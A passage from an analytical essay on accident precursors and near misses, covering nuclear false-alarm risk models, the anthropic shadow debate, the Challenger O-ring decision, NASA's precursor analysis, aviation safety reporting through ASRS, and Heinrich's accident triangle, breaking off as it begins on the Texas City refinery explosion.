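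|---|---|---|
| Low-level alarms, per country | 43 to 255 a year | US records, 1977–1983 |
| Serious alarms, per country | 0 or 2 a year | US records, 1977–1983 |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Hellman's count of crises |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The crisis of 1962 |
| Chance that leaders launch in a calm period | 0 to 100%, average 33% | One decision not to launch, in 1995 |
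| Chance that leaders launch in a crisis | 0 to 100%, average 50% | No cases |

Over 10,000 draws from these ranges, the mean probability of inadvertent war was 2% a year and the median 0.9%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. Calm periods accounted for about half of the mean. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that leaders would never launch in a calm period, the mean fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%, with a 90% range of 0.001% to 5%.

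The 33% comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives 1/(1 + 2) after one case without a launch. That seems high for the chance that a leader would start a nuclear war over a false alarm in peacetime, but a single case can't rule it out. No one can run frequent tests to get more data, as nuclear plants do with their diesel generators.

Barrett and colleagues used the same rule for the chance that a serious alarm reaches the leaders. This largely cancels out the data on alarms. Let *r* be the number of serious alarms a year in both countries together, and *T* the number of years without one reaching the leaders. A simplified version of the calculation for calm periods is then

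$$r \times \frac{1}{rT + 2} \times \frac{1}{3} \approx \frac{1}{3T}$$

With the average *r* of 1.7 and *T* at 37 years, the result is 0.87% a year, close to the share of the mean that comes from calm periods. Halving the number of alarms lowers it only to 0.85%, because fewer alarms mean fewer chances of a war but also less evidence that officers stop alarms before they reach the leaders. Barrett and colleagues saw a partial version of this effect in the full model. The rule also assumes that no serious alarm so far has reached the leaders, although Barrett and colleagues classify the 1995 rocket as one that did. Counting it that way would roughly double the result.

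The estimate for calm periods relies mainly on the fact that no accidental nuclear war has happened and on an assumption about leaders, because there is almost no data on how the last barrier performs.

Crises are more dangerous partly because they weaken the safeguards. Bruce Blair, a nuclear analyst quoted by Barrett and colleagues, wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, intelligence already points towards war, so one false alarm from a satellite or radar could be enough. The tension is a common cause, because it makes leaders readier to launch and also removes the need for a second sensor. Intelligence can also help expose a false alarm. In 1960, a new US radar system registered the rising moon as a missile attack, and officers dismissed the alarm partly because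 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

Even a low-level alarm can be dangerous in a crisis if officers don't resolve it before leaders have to decide. Barrett and colleagues assumed that resolution times follow an exponential distribution. The chance that an alarm outlasts a decision time *w* is then e^(−*w*/*y*), where *y* is the average time officers need to resolve one. The table uses their most likely values, with *y* at 3.5 minutes.

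| Apparent attack during a crisis | Decision time | Chance the alarm is unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles, United States | 20 minutes | 0.3% |
| Land-based missiles, Russia | 16 minutes | 1% |
| Missiles from a nearby submarine, United States | 3 minutes | 40% |
| Missiles from a nearby submarine, Russia | almost none | almost 100% |

At the rates of 1977–1983, a three-week crisis would bring about eight low-level alarms in each country.

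Decision time was therefore one of the inputs that contributed most to the spread of the results. The others were the number of serious alarms, whether an apparent attack came from land or from a submarine, and the chance that leaders would launch. The chance of nuclear terrorism was also very uncertain, but it had little effect because the usual false alarms were much more common.

As with reactors, the model is more useful for comparing remedies than for estimating the absolute risk. If both countries kept their submarines far from each other's coasts, the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If each kept its forces at a lower state of alert half the time, it would fall only to 0.5%.

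The top of the model's range, 7% a year, is barely below the limit of about 8% that the rule of three gives using only the 37 years without an inadvertent war. Barrett and colleagues also had to assume that Soviet and Russian alarm rates matched American ones, and that neither had changed much since 1983. NORAD has not released alarm figures since the mid-1980s.

### Luck or working safeguards?

Baum and colleagues later extended the model to all nuclear-armed states and described 14 routes to nuclear war. In six, a state deliberately strikes first during a war or crisis, and in the other eight, a state wrongly believes that another has already attacked it. Eleven of the 14 involve a mistake, such as an unintended escalation or a false alarm. Baum and colleagues gave no probabilities, because that would require judging how close each incident had come to nuclear war, and experts disagree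 about that.

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London think tank Chatham House, describes a series of "disturbing close calls". According to the Taipei Times (2014), it lists 13 cases since 1962 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used, and argues that individuals several times "saved the day", often by disobeying protocol. On this view, the world has been lucky. Baum and colleagues contrast this view with that of Bruno Tertrais, who argued in 2017 that no incident since the Second World War had come close to nuclear war.

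Part of the disagreement is about what happened. During the 1962 crisis, US ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. By one account, its captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. Hellman suggests a probability of about 25% that the submarine would have used the torpedo, reasoning that one of the two officers wanted to use it. But the submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov had helped calm the captain and that they had never been close to launching it intentionally. A precursor analyst could score the incident at 0.25 or near zero, depending on which account the analyst accepts.

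The remaining disagreement is about what counts as a safeguard. An officer whose job is to judge alarms is a safeguard, and Petrov judged correctly. The outcome was luck only if many other officers in his post would have reported the alarm and the later safeguards would then have failed. Nobody knows how likely either was, so the incident is consistent with both the view that safeguards worked and the view that luck prevented war.

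The evidence is much better for the early barriers than for the late ones. Only six of 999 low-level alarms reached a Threat Assessment Conference, so the first barrier worked well in the years on record, which supports Tertrais. But there is only one publicly known case of a leader facing the final decision over a false alarm, and one case is too little to show that the last barrier is reliable. Chatham House is right to worry about that barrier, but a list of 13 cases can't show how likely it is to fail.

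### What survivors can learn from near misses

Suppose the world has had 20 near misses, and all of them ended safely. If each had a 1% chance of causing a nuclear war, the probability that all 20 would end safely is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If each had a 50% chance, the probability is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. This suggests that the chance of a typical near miss causing a nuclear war is much closer to 1% than to 50%.

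Twenty safe outcomes do not show that every incident carried a low risk of war. If 19 had a 1% chance of war and one had a 50% chance, the probability that all 20 would end without war would still be 0.41. The record therefore doesn't rule out Kennedy's odds for 1962.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives a reason to doubt even the obvious conclusion. The paper, which is about natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, argues that observers will underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have destroyed their species, because they can observe only histories in which it survived. In the example, if a nuclear war would kill everyone, anyone left to count the near misses will find that all 20 ended safely, whether the risk was 1% or 50%. On this reasoning, survivors cannot use the record to tell which risk is the true one.

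Baum and colleagues apply the argument to nuclear war and conclude that it is more likely than the historical record suggests. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, goes further and argues that humanity is more likely to live in a world where a natural catastrophe is overdue and a small human action could trigger it.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the shadow biases risk estimates. Thomas argues that survival is itself evidence that potentially fatal events are rare, and that this cancels out the effect of the shadow. The cancellation can be shown with a little algebra. Suppose near misses occur at a rate λ, and each has a chance *q* of killing everyone. The probability of having *n* near misses in *T* years and surviving them all is

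$$\frac{e^{-\lambda T}(\lambda T)^n}{n!}\,(1-q)^n$$

This likelihood is highest when λ equals the observed rate, *n*/*T*, whatever the value of *q*. Twenty near misses in 80 years therefore suggest a rate of one every four years, with no correction needed. The factor (1 − *q*)ⁿ is larger when *q* is smaller, so it is the evidence that the near misses were not very dangerous.

People who accept the anthropic shadow argument take survival as given, so they divide the expression by the probability of surviving, e^(−λ*qT*). The best estimate of the rate is then *n*/(*T*(1 − *q*)). If *q* is 50%, the estimate is one near miss every two years, twice the observed rate. The divided expression depends on λ and *q* only through the product λ(1 − *q*), so survivors cannot distinguish frequent, deadly near misses from rarer, less deadly ones.

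The main question is whether survivors may treat their own survival as evidence. Someone who walks unhurt across 20 fields that may contain landmines has good evidence that the fields were not full of mines, even though only a living walker can think about the result. A defender of the anthropic shadow could reply that the walker existed before setting out, whereas people born after a near miss would never have existed if it had gone badly. That difference is real, but I would not expect it to remove the evidence, because the two hypotheses still give different probabilities that anyone would be here.

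 Thomas's position is the more convincing for that reason.

The dispute matters less than it first appears for nuclear war, because a war would probably leave some people alive to record it. Suppose there were 20 near misses and that one person in 100 would survive a war. If each near miss had a 50% chance of causing a war, only about one observer in 10,000 would find a record with no war. If each had a 1% chance, nearly all observers would. So 20 safe outcomes would favour the lower risk by about 10,000 to one, even if we count observers as the anthropic shadow argument does.

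Some evidence is equally good on either view of survivorship, because it concerns events that could not have killed the observers. This includes the number of low-level alarms and the share that reached a Threat Assessment Conference. Survivorship can distort only the record of the final step, from a leader's decision to a war. It does not affect the evidence about what caused individual alarms. A training tape in a live computer and a launch notice that never reached the radar operators were real weaknesses, regardless of how likely they were to lead to war.

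In January 1961 a US bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. One landed largely intact, but five of its six safety devices had failed. No accident with a nuclear weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion. Survivorship bias doesn't explain that record, because a single accidental explosion would have left plenty of people to report it.

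## Why organisations take near misses as proof of safety

One can conclude from the Goldsboro bomb either that its safety devices were unreliable, because most of them failed, or that six were enough, because it did not explode. Every near miss is ambiguous in this way, because it shows both that an accident sequence can start and that something can stop it. Bagian (2004), in *The Opportunity of Precursors*, recalls the same disagreement after Three Mile Island, when some people concluded that nuclear power was dangerous and others that the plant's safety systems had prevented a disaster.

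Which conclusion is right depends on what people knew beforehand. Suppose an analyst's prior for how often a sequence starts is worth one start in ten years, and the prior for the barrier failing is worth one failure in ten trials. The estimated accident rate is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1% a year. The next year a sequence starts and the barrier stops it. Using the same updating rule as for the diesel generators, the new estimate is

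$$\frac{2}{11} \times \frac{1}{11} \approx 0.017$$

or 1.7% a year. The barrier looks slightly better, but the sequence seems to start almost twice as often as before. If the analyst had instead begun with 100 starts in 1,000 years, one more would hardly have changed the first factor, and the estimate would have fallen to 0.9%. A near miss is therefore good news only if people already knew how often the trouble starts and were mainly unsure about the safeguard. If the trouble itself is a surprise, the near miss is bad news.

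Bagian judges a system by comparing its performance with its design specification. If a part that was never supposed to burn has burned, the design has failed, whatever happened to the vehicle.

### Experiments on lucky escapes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and so feel safer. In their first experiment, students and NASA staff and contractors rated the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project, who had cut corners under time pressure. The manager's decisions were the same in all three versions of the story, but the endings differed. In one, the mission went well. In another, a design flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft survived because of the way it happened to be facing the sun. In the third, the flaw destroyed the mission. Participants rated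 the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

A second set of experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do. Participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to drive on with a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, which would have a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Driving therefore carried a 38% risk of losing the rover. Dillon and Tinsley told only one group that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), a later article by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, reports that about three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the other group.

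Some of this could be a sensible response to evidence, since a rover that keeps surviving storms may be tougher than its engineers thought. But participants already had a figure for the risk. Dillon and Tinsley also found that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily changing their estimate of the odds.

A near miss can also make people more cautious. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) distinguish resilient near misses, which look like disasters that did not occur, from vulnerable ones, which look like disasters that almost happened. A homeowner whose house is undamaged by a hurricane may well ignore the next warning, but is more likely to take precautions if a tree fell where their car is usually parked. They found this pattern in decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water drilling.

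These experiments mostly involved one-off choices about imaginary hazards, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is in a real organisation. Airline records provide some support. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger. Two of the three researchers had also run the original experiments, so this is not an independent replication.

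### How NASA came to accept burnt O-rings

The space shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of stacked steel segments. In each joint between segments (a field joint), two rubber O-rings kept the burning gas inside, the second as a backup for the first. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

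On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 1.3 millimetres into one of the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. By Bagian's test, the joint had not performed as designed. Yet nobody raised the damage at the readiness review for the next flight.

When more damage appeared in 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 2.3 millimetres. A ring with 2.4 millimetres cut away had still sealed in the laboratory, so managers decided it was safe to fly. The margin was about 5%, on a kind of damage that was not supposed to happen. In April 1985, gas burned 4.3 millimetres into the first ring in one of the nozzle joints, well over twice the latest predicted maximum. That ring failed to seal, but the second held. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row.

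In December 1982 NASA officially stopped treating the second ring as a reliable backup, because the joint opened slightly under pressure and the ring could lose contact with the metal. But a review in February 1985 still called the damage an acceptable risk, partly because of "redundancy". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, because each safe return persuaded people that they could lower their standards a little for the next flight.

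NASA's tracking system even listed the problem as closed. In December 1985 Thiokol had asked to close it, along with other problems that had been open for more than six months, although engineers were still looking for a solution. Asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell told the commission, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's booster manager later said staff had closed it by mistake. The closure kept the problem from coming up as an open constraint when NASA reviewed *Challenger*'s readiness to fly.

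### The flights missing from the plot

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers held a three-hour teleconference about the launch of the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. The forecast was 31°F, just below freezing, and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. Some engineers thought the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings in the booster joints and make them seal more slowly.

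In *Challenger*, Cherry reproduces the graph at the centre of the discussion, which showed the joint temperature and number of damaged rings for the seven flights with damage to field joints. The worst damage was on the coldest flight, but the next worst was on one of the warmest, at 75°F, so there seemed to be no trend. Participants had left out the flights without damage because they thought they would add no information.

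Graphing only the damaged flights was a mistake, because such a graph can show how bad the damage was but not how often it occurred. All 16 undamaged flights had launched at 66°F or above. The table uses the commission's flight records and leaves out one warm flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.

| Joint temperature | Flights inspected | Damage to field joints | Damage to field or nozzle joints |
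|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 | 10 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been a 0.4% chance that the seven flights with field-joint damage would include all four cold ones. Counting nozzle-joint damage as well raises that chance to 11%, which is far weaker evidence that cold mattered. The warning was therefore clear only to someone who looked at the field joints separately, which made sense because engineers considered a leak there more dangerous.

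The leak test that technicians carried out before launch was another possible explanation, but it doesn't account for the pattern. The test forced air through the joint and could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and all four cold flights came after NASA raised the test pressure in early 1984. But of the 15 flights tested at the higher pressure, all four cold ones had damage to their field joints, compared with only two of the 11 warm ones. The chance of that happening by luck is about 1%.

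### A forecast for 31°F

Logistic regression is a standard way to estimate how a probability changes with temperature. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds of damage changes in a straight line as the temperature rises. The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988) fitted such a line to the 23 inspected flights. For a field joint tested at the higher pressure, the probability *p* that gas would erode the first ring at temperature *t*, in degrees Fahrenheit, was given by

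$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 8.3 - 0.17\,t$$

This gives about 3% at 70°F, 33% at 53°F and 95% at 31°F. The last figure is an extrapolation to a temperature 22 degrees colder than any previous launch, and its 90% range is 50% to nearly 100%.

Erosion alone would not destroy the shuttle, so the research council estimated the later steps from the damage record, as in any precursor analysis. Gas had blown past the first ring in seven of 24 cases of erosion. In two of those seven cases, it had also eroded the second ring. The second ring had never failed, so there was no record for the last step. However, a Thiokol engineer had warned in 1985 that if the second ring of a field joint came under such attack, its survival would be a "jump ball". Taking that to mean a 50% chance, the probability that a given joint would fail is

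$$0.95 \times \frac{7}{24} \times \frac{2}{7} \times 0.5 \approx 0.04$$

With six field joints, the chance that at least one would fail is about 22%. At 60°F the same calculation gives about 3%.

Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley gave a fuller analysis in the 1989 paper from which Cherry takes the graph. They estimated that the probability of catastrophic failure was at least 13% at 31°F, and would have been at least 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. Their model used only data from before the launch, but they chose the model after the accident, when they knew which joint had failed and that cold had contributed.

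The exact figure matters less than the fact that waiting for a warmer day would have removed most of the estimated risk. The uncertainty of the extrapolation was another reason to wait. But in its final recommendation, Thiokol treated the temperature data as inconclusive and supported the launch. The joint failed and *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

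### Normalised deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters had mostly followed the rules. When they found damage, they analysed it, set a limit and declared it acceptable. The accepted damage became the baseline for judging the next case. Each step looked small and reasonable to people inside, though an outsider would have seen a growing departure from the design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and argued that budgets, schedules and the way information moved through NASA reinforced it.

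The O-ring record fits much of this account. Reviewers repeatedly dismissed erosion as within previous experience, although that experience consisted of earlier unexplained damage.

One objection is that many people never came to see the damage as normal. In a 1979 memo, NASA engineers called Thiokol's view of the joint "completely unacceptable", and investigators found no reply. In late 1985 Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, told colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors until it had solved the problem. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who made the final decision did not know the recent history of the O-rings, or that Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53°F. On this view, the main failure was that the worries did not reach the people who could stop the launch. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA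 centre that managed the boosters, summarises the commission's harsher verdict that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

The two accounts are compatible, since a group that has come to regard damage as normal has little reason to report it to its superiors. A more serious difficulty is that every complex machine departs from its design somewhere, and most departures are harmless. The label "normalised deviance" is easy to apply after an accident, but to use it beforehand, an investigator has to ask why people accepted the departure. Accepting it may have been sound engineering if they understood what caused it and how bad it could become, but not if their main evidence was that nothing terrible had happened yet.

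Leveson and Katz (2004), in *White Paper on Definitions for and Approach to Anomaly Handling*, apply much the same test to the loss of *Columbia*. Insulating foam had been breaking off the shuttle's external fuel tank throughout the programme. In January 2003 a piece punctured *Columbia*'s wing during launch, and two weeks later, on re-entry, hot gas entered the hole and destroyed the vehicle. Some organisations called an anomaly "in family" if it resembled earlier ones. Leveson and Katz point out that this let those organisations treat any behaviour as normal once someone had accepted it, even if nobody had found its cause or worked out how bad it could get.

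*Columbia* also had a precursor with a different cause. *NASA Revisits Space Shuttle Close Calls*, a Space.com article, describes a 1992 strike by orbital debris that caused the same type of wing damage. An analyst who counted only foam strikes would have missed this evidence of how vulnerable the wing was.

### NASA's process for finding missing failure modes

NASA began to develop its own precursor programme in 2007, starting from the nuclear regulator's method, and described the result in its *Accident Precursor Analysis Handbook* (NASA, 2011). The process grades known dangers and is also meant to find ones missing from the existing risk model. In *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems*, Groen, Stamatelatos and colleagues (2010) regard a mismatch between the model and the real system's behaviour as the leading sign of an underestimated risk.

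In *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, Maggio, Groen and colleagues describe testing the process on more than 150 shuttle anomalies in three working sessions between 2007 and 2009. Each session included engineers, risk analysts and a facilitator.

They first screened out anomalies that clearly did not matter. They could drop a fault if the system had enough working backups and the fault could not disable several parts at once, set off other failures or damage nearby equipment. They could also drop a faulty sensor if nobody used its readings for decisions, control or warnings. By the third session, screening removed 70% of the anomalies. Burnt O-rings should not have been screened out under these rules, even if they seemed harmless to anyone who trusted the second ring, because cold stiffens both rings.

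For each remaining anomaly, the group identified the physical mechanism and asked where else it could operate and how much worse it could be. If a valve leaked a little fuel where it did no harm, for example, the group would ask what would happen if the leak were larger, or if the same kind of valve leaked next to something hot. This step depends on knowing the mechanism, and some records had too little detail to identify it.

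The group then graded both the original anomaly and the imagined variants. It defined a specific failure, such as a loss of pressure above a stated rate, and judged how likely the mechanism was to cause that failure and how likely the failure was to lead to disaster, which are rough versions of the probabilities on an event tree. It also graded the quality of its evidence. Depending on the results, the group took no further action, watched for a trend, or sent the case to analysts for detailed modelling. In the first session, this process led the group to a scenario that the shuttle's risk model had left out as too improbable, and the group recommended that analysts reconsider it.

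Two of the rules deal with false reassurance. The group needed at least two types of evidence to call something unlikely. It could cite operating experience to prove that something *can* happen, but not that it *cannot*, because Maggio and colleagues thought using it to rule something out would tend to normalise deviance.

The second rule is too strict statistically, because a long record of success is some evidence of safety. It is still useful in meetings, because a group that can settle an argument by saying "it has always been fine" may never ask whether conditions have changed.

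The third session showed how hard the problem is to eliminate. Of the anomalies that passed screening, the group sent only 5% for modelling, down from 20% in the earlier sessions. One reason was that astronauts could now inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit, so damage to it seemed less dangerous. Maggio and colleagues noted that the new safeguard was not yet fully proven, but the group did keep such damage under observation.

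### Hindsight and the price of false alarms

A sound decision can still end in an accident, and afterwards the precursors that led to it are easy to pick out from all the others. Bagian warns that people on any large project voice doubts at the last minute, sometimes so that nobody can blame them later, and a manager has to ask what data support those doubts.

The lack of hindsight only partly excuses the *Challenger* decision. Records of the undamaged flights were available the evening before launch, when engineers objected to going ahead. The 1977 Davis-Besse event also prompted written warnings before the Three Mile Island accident. But it is much harder to count the equally worrying memos about problems that never hurt anyone. Without that count, nobody can tell how often acting on such a warning would have prevented a disaster.

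The number of harmless anomalies matters a lot. NASA recorded 125 anomalies on just four shuttle flights in 2005 and 2006. Suppose a programme has 1,000 anomalies, five of which will destroy a vehicle unless engineers fix them. Suppose also that reviewers flag 90% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share of flagged cases that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
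| All anomalies | 5 | 995 | |
| Flagged by the first review | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4% |
| Flagged again by an equally accurate, independent review | 4.05 | 9.95 | 29% |

After the first review, there are about 22 false alarms for every real one. Grounding the fleet for every alarm would be worthwhile only if losing a vehicle cost more than about 23 times as much as a grounding. The second review removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but misses one in ten of the remaining dangerous cases. If the second review is cheap, it makes sense to investigate every flagged case and reserve the most expensive response for those that still look dangerous.

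The choice was easier for *Challenger*. By Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley's minimum estimates, waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have lowered the chance of disaster by about 11 percentage points. So it was worth waiting unless the delay would have been more than about a ninth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew.

False alarms also use up attention. Bagian's patient-safety centre at the US Department of Veterans Affairs found so many problems that it could easily have issued 100 alerts a day. It issued three or four a month, because staff who received too many would start to ignore them. Bagian accepted that a problem left without an alert might harm a patient, and that the centre's leaders would then take the blame.

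## Collecting near-miss reports, from aviation to AI

A warning can reach the right people in one organisation but nobody outside it. On 1 December 1974 Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington. A controller cleared the crew for the approach when they were 44 miles out, at 7,000 feet. The captain took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet. On the way down he noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that part of the route, but the crew decided that the clearance overrode it. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, about 25 miles from the airport, and all 92 people on board died.

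Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. They reported it through an anonymous programme the airline had started that January. United contacted the Dulles tower, whose controllers seemed to agree to issue the clearance closer to the airport and to watch flights on radar when they had time. United also asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and they all read it correctly. It sent a reminder to its own crews but told no other airline. *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, a review by the US Federal Aviation Administration, concludes that the crash might not have happened if the warning had been shared more widely.

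That is plausible, but a shortage of warnings was only part of the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, available online as NTSB (2022), records that the US Air Force had questioned the approach procedures in 1967. TWA itself wrote to the FAA in July 1970 that the ambiguity could be disastrous. The FAA alerted its controllers that December and cancelled the notice six months later. At the hearing after the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known pilots might misunderstand the phrase "cleared for the approach". Other witnesses said that pilots and controllers did not report hazards for fear of punishment, and asked for a system that would protect people who did.

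### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The FAA started a reporting programme in spring 1975, but pilots had little reason to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules, which let anyone report a hazard, including mechanics and cabin crew. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, so analysts can call with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it and keeps no copy. Analysts also remove anything else that could identify the people involved. But NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still on them.

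A pilot who has broken a rule can use the returned strip to prove that they reported the violation to NASA. If they reported it within ten days, the FAA will not fine them or suspend their licence, even if it learns of the violation from another source and rules against them. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA cannot use the report itself as evidence.

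Tamuz found that the incentive affects what people write. Some reports give a few facts about a wrong altitude and were apparently sent only for protection. Others describe in detail how an event could have ended in a crash, and some come from pilots who had broken no rule and gained nothing by reporting.

The analysts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) are mostly retired pilots and air traffic controllers. They look first for dangers that need immediate action, then code the other significant reports in detail and search the database for similar cases. They do not investigate or verify the reports. If a hazard looks serious, they send an alert to whoever can fix it. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

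ASRS cannot make anyone act on an alert. Connell (2004) defends this limit in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, arguing that reporters might stop trusting a body that also demanded changes. The drawback is that a warning may not lead to action in time. In the early 1990s, ASRS analysts noticed that skilled pilots were almost losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. Tamuz recounts that the finding did not reach the right people at the FAA, which acted only after several accidents.

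Removing the airline's name also prevents analysts from finding a fault specific to one airline. American Airlines set up its own programme with its pilots' union and the FAA, through which it could retrain a particular pilot or change a company procedure. But an airline working alone may see only one odd event where a national database would contain ten. British Airways designed a system for its own use, other airlines adopted it, and they later pooled their data, which gave them some of the advantages of both approaches.

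### More danger or more candour?

The number of reports in a period is the product of three quantities:

$$R = E \times r \times q$$

where *E* is the exposure, *r* is the rate of events per unit of exposure and *q* is the chance that someone reports an event. If 1,000 events happen and people report 20% of them, there are 200 reports. If the next year has only 500 events but people report 60%, there are 300. Reports have risen by half while the danger has halved.

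ASRS received about 38,000 reports a year when Connell was writing and more than 100,000 in 2023. US air traffic grew far less than that, so most of the growth must have come from a higher rate of reporting. For example, airlines can now send NASA copies of their internal reports electronically. *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* (Walsh, 2023) quotes officials who saw the latest rise as good news. The 2023 total was 52% higher than the 2020 total, but part of that rise came from an increase in flights, which the pandemic had sharply reduced in 2020.

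People also interpret falling report counts charitably. In 2025, a programme like the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but for charter and business flights, received fewer reports. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs the programme, suggested that flying might have become safer, but cautioned that people might be reporting less. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, considered less reporting more likely, because ASRS was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. If rises are always attributed to more candid reporting, and falls to safer flying or less reporting, the count can never show that flying has become more dangerous.

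Short-term changes in report counts are just as hard to interpret. ASRS received 8,846 reports in February 2026 and, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), 11,992 in June. Reports per day rose by about a quarter, but the number of alerts went from 36 to 35.

When reported errors rise, an independent detector can help show whether there were more errors or just better reporting. US air traffic controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. The FAA recorded 1,234 failures to do so in the 2009 fiscal year and 1,887 in 2010, and attributed most of the rise to better reporting, including a new no-blame programme for controllers. But at the centres that handle high-altitude traffic, where computers had been detecting these errors for years, the count rose from 353 to 489, or 39%. Everywhere else it rose by 59%. If the true number of errors grew by 39% everywhere,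 then most of the increase was real, and better reporting and detection added only about 15% to the count at the other facilities.

Where no automatic detector exists, two overlapping lists can help estimate the total number of events. Suppose one source finds 60 events, another finds 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The first source caught 12 of the second's 40, or 30%, so its 60 events suggest a total of about 200. This assumes that the sources find events independently. In practice, both are likely to catch spectacular events and miss dull ones, so the estimate is usually too low.

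Near-miss reports are still useful. The most common categories in the charter programme, altitude errors and aircraft passing too close, have made up about 32% of reports for three years running. ACSF (2026) concludes that its data can direct attention to where risk is concentrated but cannot yet measure how much the risk has changed. Even using the reports to locate risk requires some care, because pilots have an extra incentive to report errors for which the FAA might punish them.

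### The accident triangle

Many safety managers have nevertheless used counts of small events to estimate the chance of large ones. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an insurance company, whose 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention* popularised the accident triangle. He estimated that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. NewVectors' *Literature Review to Inform C3RS Evaluation*, prepared for a railway reporting scheme, describes the accepted belief that reducing close calls will reduce accidents.

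For a single kind of event, the formula for precursors implies that reducing near misses reduces injuries. If one in 300 dropped tools hits someone on the head, halving the number of dropped tools halves head injuries, as long as that proportion stays the same. Heinrich's later editions limited his ratio to accidents of the same kind happening to the same person. Problems arise when a manager adds up events with different causes.

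The invented figures below are for a company that halves its slips and falls while its leaks of flammable gas double. One slip or fall in 50,000 is fatal, and one leak in 1,000 causes an explosion, which kills ten people on average.

| | Events, first year | Events, second year | Expected deaths, first year | Expected deaths, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and falls | 500 | 250 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
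| Gas leaks | 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 510 | 270 | 0.11 | 0.205 |

The company has 47% fewer incidents but 86% more expected deaths. Something similar may happen in practice. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and fatal accidents*, found that in the Finnish construction industry, years with more deaths tended to have fewer non-fatal accidents. Reporting could partly explain this, because a company can overlook a sprained wrist far more easily than a death.

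### What low injury rates hid at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that processed ingredients for petrol. They overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour. The cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

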